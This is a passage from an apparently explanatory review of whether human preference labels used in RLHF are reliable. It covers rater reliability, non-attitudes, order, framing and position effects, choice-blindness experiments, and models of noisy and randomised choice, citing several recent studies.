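reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two chatbot replies, and had people score the replies from 1 to 100. Some people read the replies and others heard a synthetic voice speak them. With about nine people per reply, the average scores had a reliability of 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text.

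Applied in reverse, the formula converts a reliability of 0.80 with nine raters to 0.80 / (9 − 8 × 0.80) = 0.31 for one. The researchers also found 0.31 directly for a single audio rating, and 0.24 for a single text rating. The benefit of extra raters shrinks quickly. Going from one audio rater to four raises reliability from 0.31 to about 0.64, but reaching 0.90 takes another sixteen.

In these figures, unlike those for risk preference, the true scores belong to the replies, so the coefficient shows how well the ratings separate good replies from bad ones. If one rater likes detail and another likes brevity, their disagreement counts as error, even if both would give the same scores next week. A reliability of 0.24 is therefore not evidence that individual raters are inconsistent. Averaging nine people's ratings gives a better estimate of the average opinion because it cancels out differences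 of taste as well as noise.

The scores also contain variation that doesn't matter for training. The coefficient counts it as error when one person scores every reply higher than others do, though this doesn't change which of two replies that person prefers. Differences between replies to different prompts raise the coefficient, but RLHF never compares those replies. The researchers cite earlier work in which people agreed on 63% of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. If each side wins half the time, that gives a reliability of 1 − 0.37/0.50 = 0.26 for one comparison, close to the figure for a single text score.

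As with repeated questions, answers are less reliable when the choice is close. Broukhim and colleagues sorted the prompts by the gap between an AI model's scores for the two replies. A single person's ratings gave the same winner as the full panel's 76–78% of the time where the gap was widest, but only 49–52% of the time where it was narrowest.

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the errors in different answers are independent. Asking one person nine questions in an afternoon can violate this assumption, because the same mood affects all nine answers. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* concludes that measuring a stable trait may require data from more than one session.

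### Whether there is a preference to measure

Classical test theory defines a true score for everyone, even someone who answers at random. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an answer in RLHF sometimes reflects no underlying preference. They draw on two ideas from research on surveys and decisions.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions correlated poorly with their own earlier answers. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers.

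A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed evidence that people form preferences this way in 1995. For instance, people sometimes choose gamble A over gamble B but put a higher price on B. A constructed preference still shows which considerations can influence the person, but different ones might come to mind next time.

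Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to the 44 PRISM cases in which someone scored an identical exchange inconsistently:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct answer about whether you can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 | A reply that just repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
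| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

The researchers categorized the exchanges using both the scores and their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each one. They mostly used "non-attitude" when they couldn't think of a plausible preference. All 25 non-attitudes involved greetings, thanks or factual questions, and none of the four exchanges about contested values got that label. So these cases give little support to the paper's broader concern that people lack real preferences on the value questions that matter most for alignment.

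### The near-duplicate test

Even the 20% inconsistency rate for near-duplicates in PRISM includes many pairs with different replies, since only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies.

The much higher figure of 56% for the median PRISM participant may not measure inconsistency. It seems to come from a larger pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. In PRISM, people score competing replies to the same prompt, so many of these pairs probably contain different replies, which people are supposed to score differently. The overall rate in this pool is about 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, as we would expect if most of the differences in scores came from the replies.

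The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Nobody saw a prompt twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts. They report that people's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases, or 36%. This includes four pairs in which the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful, such as a more graphic request about animal abuse. In about 106 of the 240 cases, people scored the more harmful prompt higher, and the paper's own appendix classes those answers as consistent. Counting them as consistent lowers the rate to 20%.

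Each of the other three pairs was the same request in different words, and people's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. But the average scores for these two prompts were 80 and 65, so people generally found the first wording worse, perhaps because it mentioned ignoring alarms. Two questions about reverse-engineering an app are better evidence of instability, because their averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart.

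### The harm labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues' most worrying result is that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. This could mean that an AI company's safety data depends heavily on people who don't know what they think, but both the number and this interpretation have problems.

The researchers began by sorting the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each person, they calculated:

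inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / variance of the same number of that person's scores picked at random

They split people at the median ratio, then repeatedly drew five people from the whole group, the low-ratio half or the high-ratio half and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with the whole group, the verdict changed for 17 prompts in the low-ratio half and 11 in the high-ratio half.

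Removing the inconsistent half therefore flipped 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11%. The published 18.6% appears to add the 11 flips from removing the consistent half, for a total of 28 out of 150. Removing a random half of the group would also flip some verdicts, particularly because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. The paper doesn't include that comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 17 flips were due to inconsistency.

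More importantly, the ratio measures how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, not whether they give the same answer to the same question. Five prompts about self-harm, for example, might range from a question about warning signs to a request for methods. Someone who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has drawn careful distinctions, but will tend to get a higher ratio than someone who gives all five a 90. A filter on this ratio is therefore more likely to remove the careful rater.

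A strict person who gives high scores to everything on a dangerous theme, and low scores only to innocent prompts elsewhere, automatically gets a low ratio. This may explain why the low-ratio half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, a difference that Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign that inconsistency makes people more permissive. If so, filtering out people with high ratios would make the labels stricter without making them more accurate.

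The filter doesn't seem to single out any demographic group. Li and colleagues found that more educated people gave lower harm scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that education and other personal traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio. The filter instead risks removing people who see differences within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting people this way would improve a reward model.

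### From inconsistent answers to no preference

Even with a proper retest, inconsistent answers are weak evidence that someone has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues, however, interpret agreement of around 50% on repeated two-option questions as a likely sign that people have no preference (non-attitudes). In their formal model, a person either prefers one of the two options or has no preference, and anyone with a preference should give the same answer nearly every time.

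Weak preferences don't fit this model well. The paper accepts elsewhere that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, but two of that person's answers will match only 62.5% of the time. Someone with no preference would match 50% of the time. The paper recommends 15–20 repeated items per person, and even with 20, the margin of error around 50% is about 22 percentage points. A test this short can catch someone who answers wildly, but it can't reliably distinguish a weak preference from none.

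Averaging is a better test, because pure noise has a reliability of zero however many answers we combine. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.1, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.77 for the average of thirty answers that all depend on the same preference. Frey and colleagues found a similar pattern in attitudes to risk. Their self-report measures had an average correlation of only 0.20 with one another, but combining them revealed a general factor that was related to real activities such as smoking. This factor was highly stable among 109 people who returned after six months. Survey researchers likewise identified non-attitudes from answers that had low retest correlations and also failed to predict behavior or correlate with related opinions.

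A person can also be indifferent between two options and still have preferences about them. Someone who likes two poems equally will pick at random, and the Bradley-Terry model will correctly estimate a utility difference of zero. The person who scored a routine greeting at 10, 50 and 100 may have been satisfied each time but not known what number a satisfactory greeting deserves. She might still choose that greeting over a rude reply every time.

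Ambivalent people are the hardest to handle. The person who scored the Kanye West reply at 87 and then 54 may value both balance and directness, and have focused more on a different one each time. Removing such people would leave those who consistently see only one side, and a reward model trained on their answers would show more certainty than the original group had. Consistent answers can also be invalid. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every retest, even if the developer meant something else.

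## How order, format and presentation change answers

Averaging many answers removes random variation, but not shifts caused by how the question is asked. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy about emergencies such as a disease that will probably kill 800 people. Respondents chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and one that had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. When the first question gave the number of people who would be saved, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79% when it described the same outcomes by the number who would die.

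A reward model would learn that people avoid risk in emergencies if it were trained on one wording, and that they seek it if trained on the other.

### Question order in choices between gambles

The previous question can also affect an answer. Studies of repeated choices usually shuffle the questions each time, so people see the same pair of gambles after different questions. Some of the inconsistency in these studies may therefore come from the shuffling, and people's preferences may be steadier than they look.

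Spicer and colleagues tested this by repeating the order as well as the questions. They recruited 166 people and analysed 155, leaving out 11 who too often chose a plainly worse gamble. Everyone saw the same 50 pairs of gambles four times. The first and third rounds used one order, and the second and fourth used another. Participants didn't learn how their gambles turned out until the end, when the computer picked one choice and paid out on it.

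Across all comparisons between two rounds, people made the same choice 80.7% of the time. Matching the order made no detectable difference, and the statistical analysis favored "no effect" by roughly 100 to 1. However, rounds with matching orders were always two rounds apart, and choices agreed less as the distance between rounds grew, so distance could have hidden a benefit of matching. A second experiment fixed this by varying the sequence of rounds, with 28 people answering a more varied set of questions twelve times over three days. They made the same choice 76.0% of the time, and matching the order again had no effect.

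This kind of test is better at detecting large order effects than small ones. Suppose someone picks gamble A with probability p₁ after one set of questions and p₂ after another. If her answers are otherwise independent, matching the order raises the chance of two identical answers by (p₁ − p₂)². A shift from 55% to 65% therefore changes agreement by one percentage point, while a 30-point shift changes it by nine. The second experiment was precise enough to make an average change in agreement of much more than one point unlikely, but its results are consistent with typical shifts of up to about ten points in the probability of choosing a gamble.

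As people grew more consistent with repetition, they increasingly seemed to follow simple rules. In the first experiment they moved towards whichever gamble had the smaller chance of the worst outcome, and in the second towards the gamble whose worst outcome was less bad. Their choices didn't get better by the usual standards. They became less likely to choose the gamble with the higher average payout in the first experiment, and there was no clear change in the second. Their choices also didn't clearly move closer to expected utility, a standard that allows for each person's own attitude to risk.

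One theory of inconsistency holds that repetition helps people discover what they really prefer. These results fit that theory only if people really prefer to avoid the worst outcome. They may instead have found a quick way to get through hundreds of similar questions. When an annotator's answers become more consistent, a developer can't tell from the consistency alone whether the annotator has discovered a preference or found a shortcut.

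### Question order in moral judgments

Order has a much clearer effect on moral judgments. The philosophers above, along with 921 academics from other fields, also rated two ways of stopping a runaway boxcar from killing five people, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In the Switch case, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the Push case, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Instead of Push, half of the participants saw a Drop case, in which a lever drops the person onto the track.

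When Switch came first, 24% of people gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. Order mainly affected the ratings of Switch. Its average went from 3.2 (slightly good) when people saw it first to 4.2 (slightly bad) when they saw it after Push or Drop. The average for Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. People seem fairly sure that pushing the hiker is wrong, and after saying so, they judge the switch more harshly.

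The order of the cases changed philosophers' answers about as much as other academics' answers. Among ethics professors, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26% with Switch first to 56% with Push or Drop first, but 99 professors are too few to conclude that order affects ethicists more than other philosophers. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before each answer and consider how they would respond to variants of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but order affected them just as much.

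The effect on general principles is less certain. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases also changed which moral principles philosophers accepted afterwards. In the later study, 59% of philosophers who saw Switch first said it was worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. That difference could easily be due to chance.

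There are several possible reasons why order mattered here and not in the gambling experiments. Spicer and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly found order effects when people estimated or rated things, while their own participants chose between two options. This can't be the whole explanation, because the disease question also offered two options, and the philosophers' answers to it moved closer to an even split when it followed a similar question with the opposite wording. Spicer and colleagues also suggest that after dozens of gambles, people judge each one against all those they have seen, so the one just before it has little influence.

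The most likely reason, though, is that Push and Switch are closely related. Someone who has just condemned killing one person to save five may feel she has to explain why the next case is different. In a shuffled list of 50 gambles, one answer rarely sets a precedent for the next. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

If this is right, order effects in RLHF will depend on how developers arrange the comparisons. An annotator who compares a poem with a piece of tax advice will probably carry little over from one to the other. Someone who judges five similar refusals in a row is closer to the philosophers' situation. Active query selection could make order effects worse, since it often selects similar cases and can't freely shuffle their order.

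Some of these effects may be less irrational than they look. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it sensible to prefer the certain option. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the wording should then have affected answers to both questions equally, and it affected the second less. They leave open that some other reading would make the answers reasonable.

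### The position of the options

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. Position had an unusually large influence there because the pairs did not differ in any other way.

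People seem to be much less affected by order when they compare AI outputs. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in multiple languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two options swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, and some of the remaining changes must have been ordinary noise. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where responses appeared in random positions, people preferred the second response almost exactly half the time. That rules out a shared bias toward one position, but individual biases could still cancel out if half of the annotators favored the first response and half favored the second.

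Annotators can choose the second response more often without being biased towards its position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The annotators may have favored the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The helpfulness ratings leaned towards the second response by about the same amount, which fits both explanations. Annotators saw both responses while rating them, so order could have affected the ratings too.

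Randomising positions stops this bias from favouring either answer overall, but the bias still adds noise that makes preferences look weaker. Suppose poem A has a utility 1 higher than poem B, so that without any bias people would pick it 73% of the time. If the poem on the right gets a bonus of 2, people will pick A 95% of the time when it is on the right and 27% of the time when it is on the left, or 61% overall. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the combined answers will still rank A above B, but will estimate a difference of 0.45 instead of 1. A developer who has recorded the positions can avoid this by adding a term for position to the model.

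A bonus of 2 would be extreme for human annotators, but perhaps not for the language models that increasingly replace them. On data where people split evenly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second response more than 60% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a stronger case, in which Llama 3.1 70B compared pairs of product descriptions in both orders. When the model had written one of the two descriptions, position decided the outcome for 72% of pairs. Its own descriptions won 63% of all these trials, but 83% of the pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both orders. The 83% may be too high for the typical pair, since the model is more likely to repeat its verdict when the difference is clear.

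### Choosing, pricing and matching

People can also express a preference in different ways, such as choosing an option, rating it or naming a price. When equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking, psychologists call this procedure invariance. Any method that represents preferences with a single set of utilities assumes something like it, but the assumption often fails.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people's preferences between gambles can reverse depending on whether they are asked to choose or to name a price. A 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 both pay $9 on average. Given a pair like this, many people choose the likelier win but ask for more money to sell the long shot. If the price of a gamble reflects its utility, no utilities can produce both answers. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because someone can be consistent within each format and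 still contradict herself between them.

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, found similar contradictions in moral judgment. Across six studies, 719 people judged both killing a person directly to save many others and killing a person through some intervening mechanism to save only a few. They rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated the actions separately, but as better when they evaluated them side by side. This may be because it is hard to tell whether saving ten people is a lot until you see that the alternative saves two, whereas killing someone directly seems bad without any comparison.

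The researchers also used matching tasks, in which people fill in a number that would make two options equally good. Someone might answer that a direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as acceptable as the indirect one. If it saves 50, we can infer that she thinks it is better. People favored direct killing more often when matching than when choosing or rating. This also happened when the same people did more than one task, so it wasn't just a difference between groups.

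In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025), 500 people compared pairs of treatments, one more effective and the other better for patients' quality of life. They gave effectiveness more weight in matching tasks than in choice or rating tasks, and more when they evaluated the treatments together than one after the other.

People answer the pricing and matching tasks with a number, and they seem to give more weight to whatever the question expresses as a number, such as the prize or the lives saved. If so, none of the formats is a neutral measure of what people want. RLHF mostly avoids visible contradictions by using one format throughout, but a reward model could learn a different ranking from another format.

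### Rating and ranking AI outputs

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), the best-known comparison of formats for judging AI outputs, had people rate individual responses from 1 to 7 and had people say which of two responses was better or that they were equal. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons on about 60% of 500 pairs.

Most of those disagreements involved a tie. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14%. Ties are common with ratings because a seven-point scale is so coarse that two responses can both deserve a 6 even if one is slightly better.

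Thirteen annotators gave the ratings and another thirteen made the comparisons, so the 60% mixes the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people who all made comparisons, they gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. As a rough check, the same scoring can be applied to the paper's figures for ratings against comparisons, which gives 40.6% plus half of 45%, or about 63%. By this measure, people using different formats disagreed no more than people using the same format.

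That comparison slightly understates the effect of the format. The 62.7% comes from comparing one person with the combined verdict of three others, while the 63% comes from comparing two combined verdicts, which should agree more often because they contain less noise. So the format probably has some effect, but much less than the 60% suggests.

Ratings and choices agree much better when the same people give both. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate two responses from 1 to 5 and then say which was better and by how much. The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. This probably overstates the agreement, because annotators had just given the ratings and may have wanted their choices to match. The researchers also kept only the three most similar preferences for each task and discarded the tasks with the widest disagreement. When two responses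 had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so asking for a choice revealed differences that the ratings had missed.

The feedback format can also affect which AI system seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When human judges compared these picks with responses from an older OpenAI model, the picks of the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for those of the ratings-trained model. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings-trained model came out 0.7 points ahead. That gap means very little with 553 test prompts, so the safer conclusion is that the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared when people rated the responses.

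Forcing a choice may also magnify differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote losing responses to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, and tested whether language models used as judges changed their verdict. The judges changed it in about 35% of cases when they compared responses directly, and in 9% when they scored them separately. On another set of responses of equal quality, the judges gave both responses in a pair the same score at least 84% of the time, but called a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons. This experiment tested only language models, so it is unclear whether people show the same difference.

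### When annotators don't notice a swapped choice

Wu asked 50 people on the research platform Prolific to pick the better of two AI responses in each of 20 pairs. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed only the chosen response and asked why they had chosen it. On four of these pages, Wu secretly showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

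People pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown a response that called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it for being specific and accurate. Language models sorted all 200 reasons by which response they described:

| What the reason described | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
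| The response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The response on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 | 35.5% |

This is good evidence that annotators won't reliably catch errors in the record of their choices. If a software bug reversed some labels, a developer couldn't count on annotators to report it. The written reasons aren't a dependable check either, since 42 of them supported a response the annotator had rejected.

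Wu goes further and treats the result as evidence against the assumption that annotators have stable preferences. But the experiment doesn't measure stability, because nobody answered the same question twice. Someone can have a clear preference for one response, forget its wording a moment later, and trust the heading on the screen. She might also assume she had clicked the wrong button, and she couldn't check because the other response was no longer on the page.

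The reasons people gave suggest that many held on to their original choice. Of the 111 reasons that described one particular response, 62% described the one the person had actually picked. The 9% may also understate how many people noticed, because it counts only explicit statements that the response was the wrong one, not criticism of the response. In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who had never objected described the swap, which brings the number who showed some awareness to 20 out of 50. Some of the nine may have noticed at the time and said nothing, while others may have worked it out afterwards.

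Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably close. A swap between two similar responses is easier to miss and matters less.

The experiment does not imply that 91%, or any other percentage, of preference labels are wrong, because the labels were the choices people made before the swap, and ordinary annotation doesn't involve a swap. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but that measures how much damage wrong labels do, not how common they are.

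Showing people the same pairs again later would be a better test. If they returned to their original choices as often after a swap as without one, they had probably lost track of what they picked. If they more often chose the response that the page had shown as their choice, the swap had changed their preference. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping photographs of faces changed people's preferences in this way.

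## Why the same person answers differently

People sometimes change their answer even when they see the same question in the same form. This has at least six explanations, and an algorithm that learns from the answers should respond differently to each. Suppose an annotator picks poem A over poem B seven times out of ten. She may prefer A and sometimes pick B by mistake, her taste may vary from day to day, or she may want to see some of both.

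### Response noise and preference noise

Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, distinguish two places where randomness can enter a choice. Response noise is random error that comes in after a person has compared two options with a fixed utility. The person chooses A if

u(A) − u(B) + ε > 0

where ε is a random number that changes with every answer and averages zero. In the version that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, ε follows a bell curve. If it follows a logistic curve instead, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. The two curves have nearly the same shape, so the models usually make similar predictions.

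Preference noise is variation in the utility itself from one question to the next. A change of mood might make someone more cautious, for example, or a different consideration might come to mind. The person always picks whichever option is better by her utility at that moment, so

P(A chosen over B) = P(u(A) > u(B))

where u is now random. To see how the two models differ, suppose someone judges kidney patients by only two features:

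utility = w × years of life gained + (1 − w) × years waiting

Under response noise, her w is always 0.6, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts utility differences to choice probabilities. Under preference noise, she makes no errors, but her w varies evenly between 0.38 and 0.82, averaging 0.6.

| Patient A compared with patient B | Utility difference at w = 0.6 | Picks A under response noise | Picks A under preference noise |
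|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 5 more years, has waited 5 fewer | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Gains 10 more years, has waited 10 fewer | 2 | 88% | 73% |
| Gains 1 more year, has waited 1 more | 1 | 73% | 100% |

Both models predict the same choice probabilities for the first pair, so repeating the question any number of times can't distinguish them. Doubling both gaps doubles the utility difference, which makes errors rarer under response noise. It doesn't change the error rate under preference noise, because A still wins exactly when w is above 0.5. In the third pair, A is better on both features, so it wins under preference noise whatever w is, but response noise produces errors as often as in the first pair.

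Pairs like the third, where one option is plainly worse, are therefore a good test of the two kinds of noise. Bhatia and Loomes point out that response noise alone predicts far more choices of the worse option than people make, while preference noise alone predicts none. Loomes and Sugden's participants picked the plainly worse lottery in 1.4% of their answers, so neither kind of noise explains the answers by itself.

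When both kinds of noise are present, the option a person chooses most often may not be the one she prefers most often. In an example from Bhatia and Loomes, a person chooses between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. Her utility from x dollars is x^α, so she prefers the certain $5 whenever α is below 1. If α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, she prefers it 60% of the time. But with response noise, she picks the gamble slightly more than half the time. When she prefers the gamble, the utility difference can be as large as 3, and errors are rare. When she prefers the $5, the difference is never more than 0.66, so she often picks the gamble by mistake.

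Response noise can also make people who like an option less choose it more often, so their choices rank them in the wrong order. Apesteguia and Ballester show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that this can happen in standard models of response noise. In the $5 example without preference noise, someone with an α of 0.5 picks the gamble 34% of the time, while a more cautious person with an α of 0.1 picks it 37% of the time. The smaller α brings the utilities of the two options closer together, so errors become more common.

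### Lapses of attention

People may also stop paying attention now and then and answer at random. If this happens at a fixed rate, then

P(A chosen over B) = lapse rate × ½ + (1 − lapse rate) × P(A chosen when attentive)

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. *MORAL* (2022), which describes a way of teaching AI agents to balance several goals, includes a test with simulated people who answer at random 30% of the time. These people would get 15% of even the most obvious questions wrong.

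Questions with an obvious answer are therefore a natural test for lapses. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students six easy choices between lotteries, three times each. If the lapse rate were 10%, about 14% of students would change their answer to a given question at least once. The actual figures ranged from 0% to 6% across the questions and averaged about 2%, which implies a lapse rate of around 1%. But these students were in a laboratory for 45 minutes with money at stake, and annotators who label text for hours may lapse more often.

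A person's error rate probably isn't fixed. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) found that errors depend on the costs and benefits of effort. It estimates that, on a complex but common type of task, ignoring errors from inattention biases measured risk aversion by 50% for the median person.

### Indifference

If u(A) = u(B), a person has no reason to pick one over the other, and any mixture of answers is consistent with her utility. A small bonus can test whether indifference explains her varying answers. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries should always choose A once it pays ten cents more, whereas under response noise or preference noise the bonus would usually make little difference.

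In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each. Participants could also put off a decision, at a small expected cost. If a person chose different lotteries from the same menu, the researchers treated those lotteries as equally good for that person. They then checked whether one ranking, with ties allowed, could explain all of each person's 75 decisions.

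A single consistent ranking of the lotteries could explain the choices of 80 people (26%), though for 46 of them only if ties were allowed. For the other 74%, indifference wasn't enough to explain the inconsistency. For example, someone might seem indifferent between two lotteries when offered just those two, but always pick the same one from a larger menu.

Indifference may be less common with ordinary questions, since four of the seven lotteries had the same average payout. It is also hard to distinguish from preference noise, because 65 of the 80 people also passed the tests for noise. The other 15 were faster, averaging 10.3 seconds per decision compared with 12.6 for the 65, which Dohmen and Gerasimou take as a sign of clear preferences with ties. But at least 19 of the 65 never switched between lotteries, so the comparison is weak evidence about why the others did.

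### Deliberate randomization

Some people may give different answers on purpose. In this model, a person chooses the probability p that maximises

V(p) = the value of getting A with probability p and B otherwise

A person may prefer choosing at random between two options if she is unsure how to judge them and wants to avoid the worst case. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 4 by one standard, and the values are reversed by another. Either option could be worth only 4, but a coin flip between them is worth 7 on average by both standards.

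Agranov and Ortoleva tested this by making the repetition obvious. The students first answered ten questions several times each, with other questions in between. Later, they answered seven of the questions again, each three times in a row, and knew about the repetition in advance. One randomly selected answer in the experiment would determine their payment for these questions, so a student who answered A, B, A had a two-thirds chance of getting A if that question was selected.

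When the repeats were far apart, 90% of students gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the repeats came in a row, 71% still did. Nearly all of the switching was on four hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. On the average hard question, 46% of students varied their answers across distant repeats and 41% across consecutive ones. When three answers aren't all the same, two of the three pairs differ, so two answers picked at random from the same student's three would differ 31% of the time for distant repeats and 27% for consecutive ones.

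It seems unlikely that so many moods or judgments changed within seconds. Students spent ten seconds on a hard question the first time and less than three on each consecutive repeat, about as long as they needed to move the mouse. Of the 52 students who varied their consecutive answers and gave explanations the researchers could classify, 41 said they had done it deliberately, mostly to spread their risk. When the researchers offered coin flips for five cents each, 29% of the students bought at least one.

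Students also varied their answers when the stakes were larger or the question was on a different topic. Half of 26 students varied their answers to a single lottery question when the payouts were ten times as high. In another test, 42% of 57 students varied their answers when choosing between giving three people $13 each and a less equal split with a larger total.

### How much switching is deliberate?

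These results show that some people like to randomize when they know a question will repeat, but not that people do so when a question repeats without warning, which is closer to how most preference data are collected. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) argues that most ordinary switching comes from noise, which has more effect when two options are close in utility.

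Agranov and Ortoleva rejected this explanation because differences in expected utility didn't account for the gap between hard and easy questions. But the two options' average payouts differed by 15 to 60 tokens in their easy pairs and by at most 7.25 in their hard ones. Because they tested no pairs in between, their data can't separate the effect of a question being hard from the effect of its options being close in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues added 30 intermediate pairs and found that people became steadily more consistent as the utility difference grew.

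Their first experiment also directly compared switching with deliberate mixing. 103 students answered 37 lottery questions four times each, with the repeats spread out. For each question, they then chose one of five urns, which gave them a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of the first lottery. If students had switched because they wanted a mixture, their urn choices should have resembled their earlier answers.

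Students chose an urn containing a mix of lotteries in 945 cases, and its proportions matched their four earlier answers in only 15% of them. If students had privately randomized those answers with their preferred probability, about 40% would have matched. Even then, many would have missed by chance, just as four flips of a fair coin give two heads only 37.5% of the time. In 61% of the 945 cases, the student had given the same answer all four times. Among all the cases where the earlier answers varied, the student chose an urn with only one lottery in it about half the time.

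People also randomized much less when they had to pay for it. In an online experiment with 221 participants, they took a free coin flip 11.9% of the time and a paid one 4.5% of the time, and 165 people never paid for one. Yet their answers to repeated questions varied in 32% of cases. Of the 198 participants who noticed that questions repeated, 167 said they had tried to be consistent. Only ten of the other 31 mentioned hedging or something like it.

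In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen tested whether experiments that announce repeated questions suggest to people that they should vary their answers. They hinted strongly to some participants that the researchers didn't want varied answers, but this made no difference. In their main experiment, 84 people answered each question twenty times on one screen. About half varied their answers in all four kinds of decision, and 17% never did.

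The layout still affected how often people mixed their answers. Nearly 70% of people mixed them at least once even when one bet was plainly better, such as an 80% chance of $25 instead of a 20% chance. That share fell to around 40% when people answered one question at a time and learned immediately whether that answer counted. Some people had apparently treated the twenty answers as a portfolio, and stopped when they had to consider each answer alone.

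In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) asked whether people like the mixtures they create. Participants used a slider to combine two lotteries, then saw their mixture again alongside one of the originals. Anyone who preferred the mixture should have put all the weight on it, but people put at least 90% of the weight on it in only 15% of cases, less than the 18% expected by chance. In 76% of cases, they leaned towards the lottery they had favored the first time, as they would if they had an ordinary preference plus noise. Random answers would have produced 60–69%, however, which makes this evidence weaker. Adeney concludes that people are usually better off with the option they choose most often than with a mixture.

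Deliberate randomization therefore probably explains only a small part of the switching in ordinary preference data. It could matter more for an annotator who sees near-identical comparisons in a row and thinks it would be unfair or risky to favor one side every time.

### Learning and simplification

The last explanation is that the utility changes over the course of the questioning:

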